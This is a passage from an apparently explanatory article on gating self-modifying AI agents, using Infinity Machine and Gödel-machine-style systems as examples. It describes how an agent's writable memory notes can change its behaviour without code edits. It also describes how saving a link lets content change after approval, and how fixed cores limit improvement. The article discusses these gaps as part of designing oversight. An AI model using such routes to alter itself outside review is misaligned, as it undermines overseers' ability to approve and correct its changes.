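An agent with writable memory can change its behavior without editing its code. In Infinity Machine's rejected edit, for example, four short notes doubled the cost. The gate caught this because Ganesan treats the agent's notes as part of its editable area and tests changes to them like any other edit.

Testing every note separately would be expensive. Grading those four notes cost $8.22, and at that price per test, a shop whose agent saved 50 notes a day would pay about $411 a day. The core could instead apply each note only to the current customer, then test the day's notes together before making them permanent. If the group failed, the core could test smaller groups to find the cause.

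The core should also save the full text of each note, because when Ash saved a link to an outside document instead, the content could change after any approval. Infinity Machine attaches the IDs of the supporting runs to each note, so a reviewer can check the evidence and remove notes based on a bad run.

### What tight restrictions give up

Strict rules can also block useful changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that keeping the evaluation and selection of hyperagents fixed improves stability and safety but limits how far the system can improve itself.

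Infinity Machine provides some evidence of this drawback. Its search strategies belong to the core, so the agents can't rewrite them. After a session on a quantum-computing problem found nothing, Ganesan wrote new strategies for mathematical tasks by hand. The next session found a solution with 10 terms, while the best published one had 12. This is only one comparison, but it suggests the core contained something worth changing. Ganesan now wants the system to propose new strategies through the gate.

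Agents can still improve a lot under restrictions. Without network access or any change to the underlying model, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised its agent's success rate on 60 programming tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. On a harder set of tasks that it hadn't evolved on, the rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7%. No published experiment seems to have run the same system with looser and tighter restrictions, so nobody knows how much a protected core typically reduces improvement.

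Some of the loss comes from using the same rule to decide which edits to deploy and which to keep developing. An edit that isn't ready for customers may still lead to better ones, as happened with the lower-scoring ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent. A system can keep such versions in its archive and let them produce further edits in isolation, while using only versions that pass the full gate for real work.
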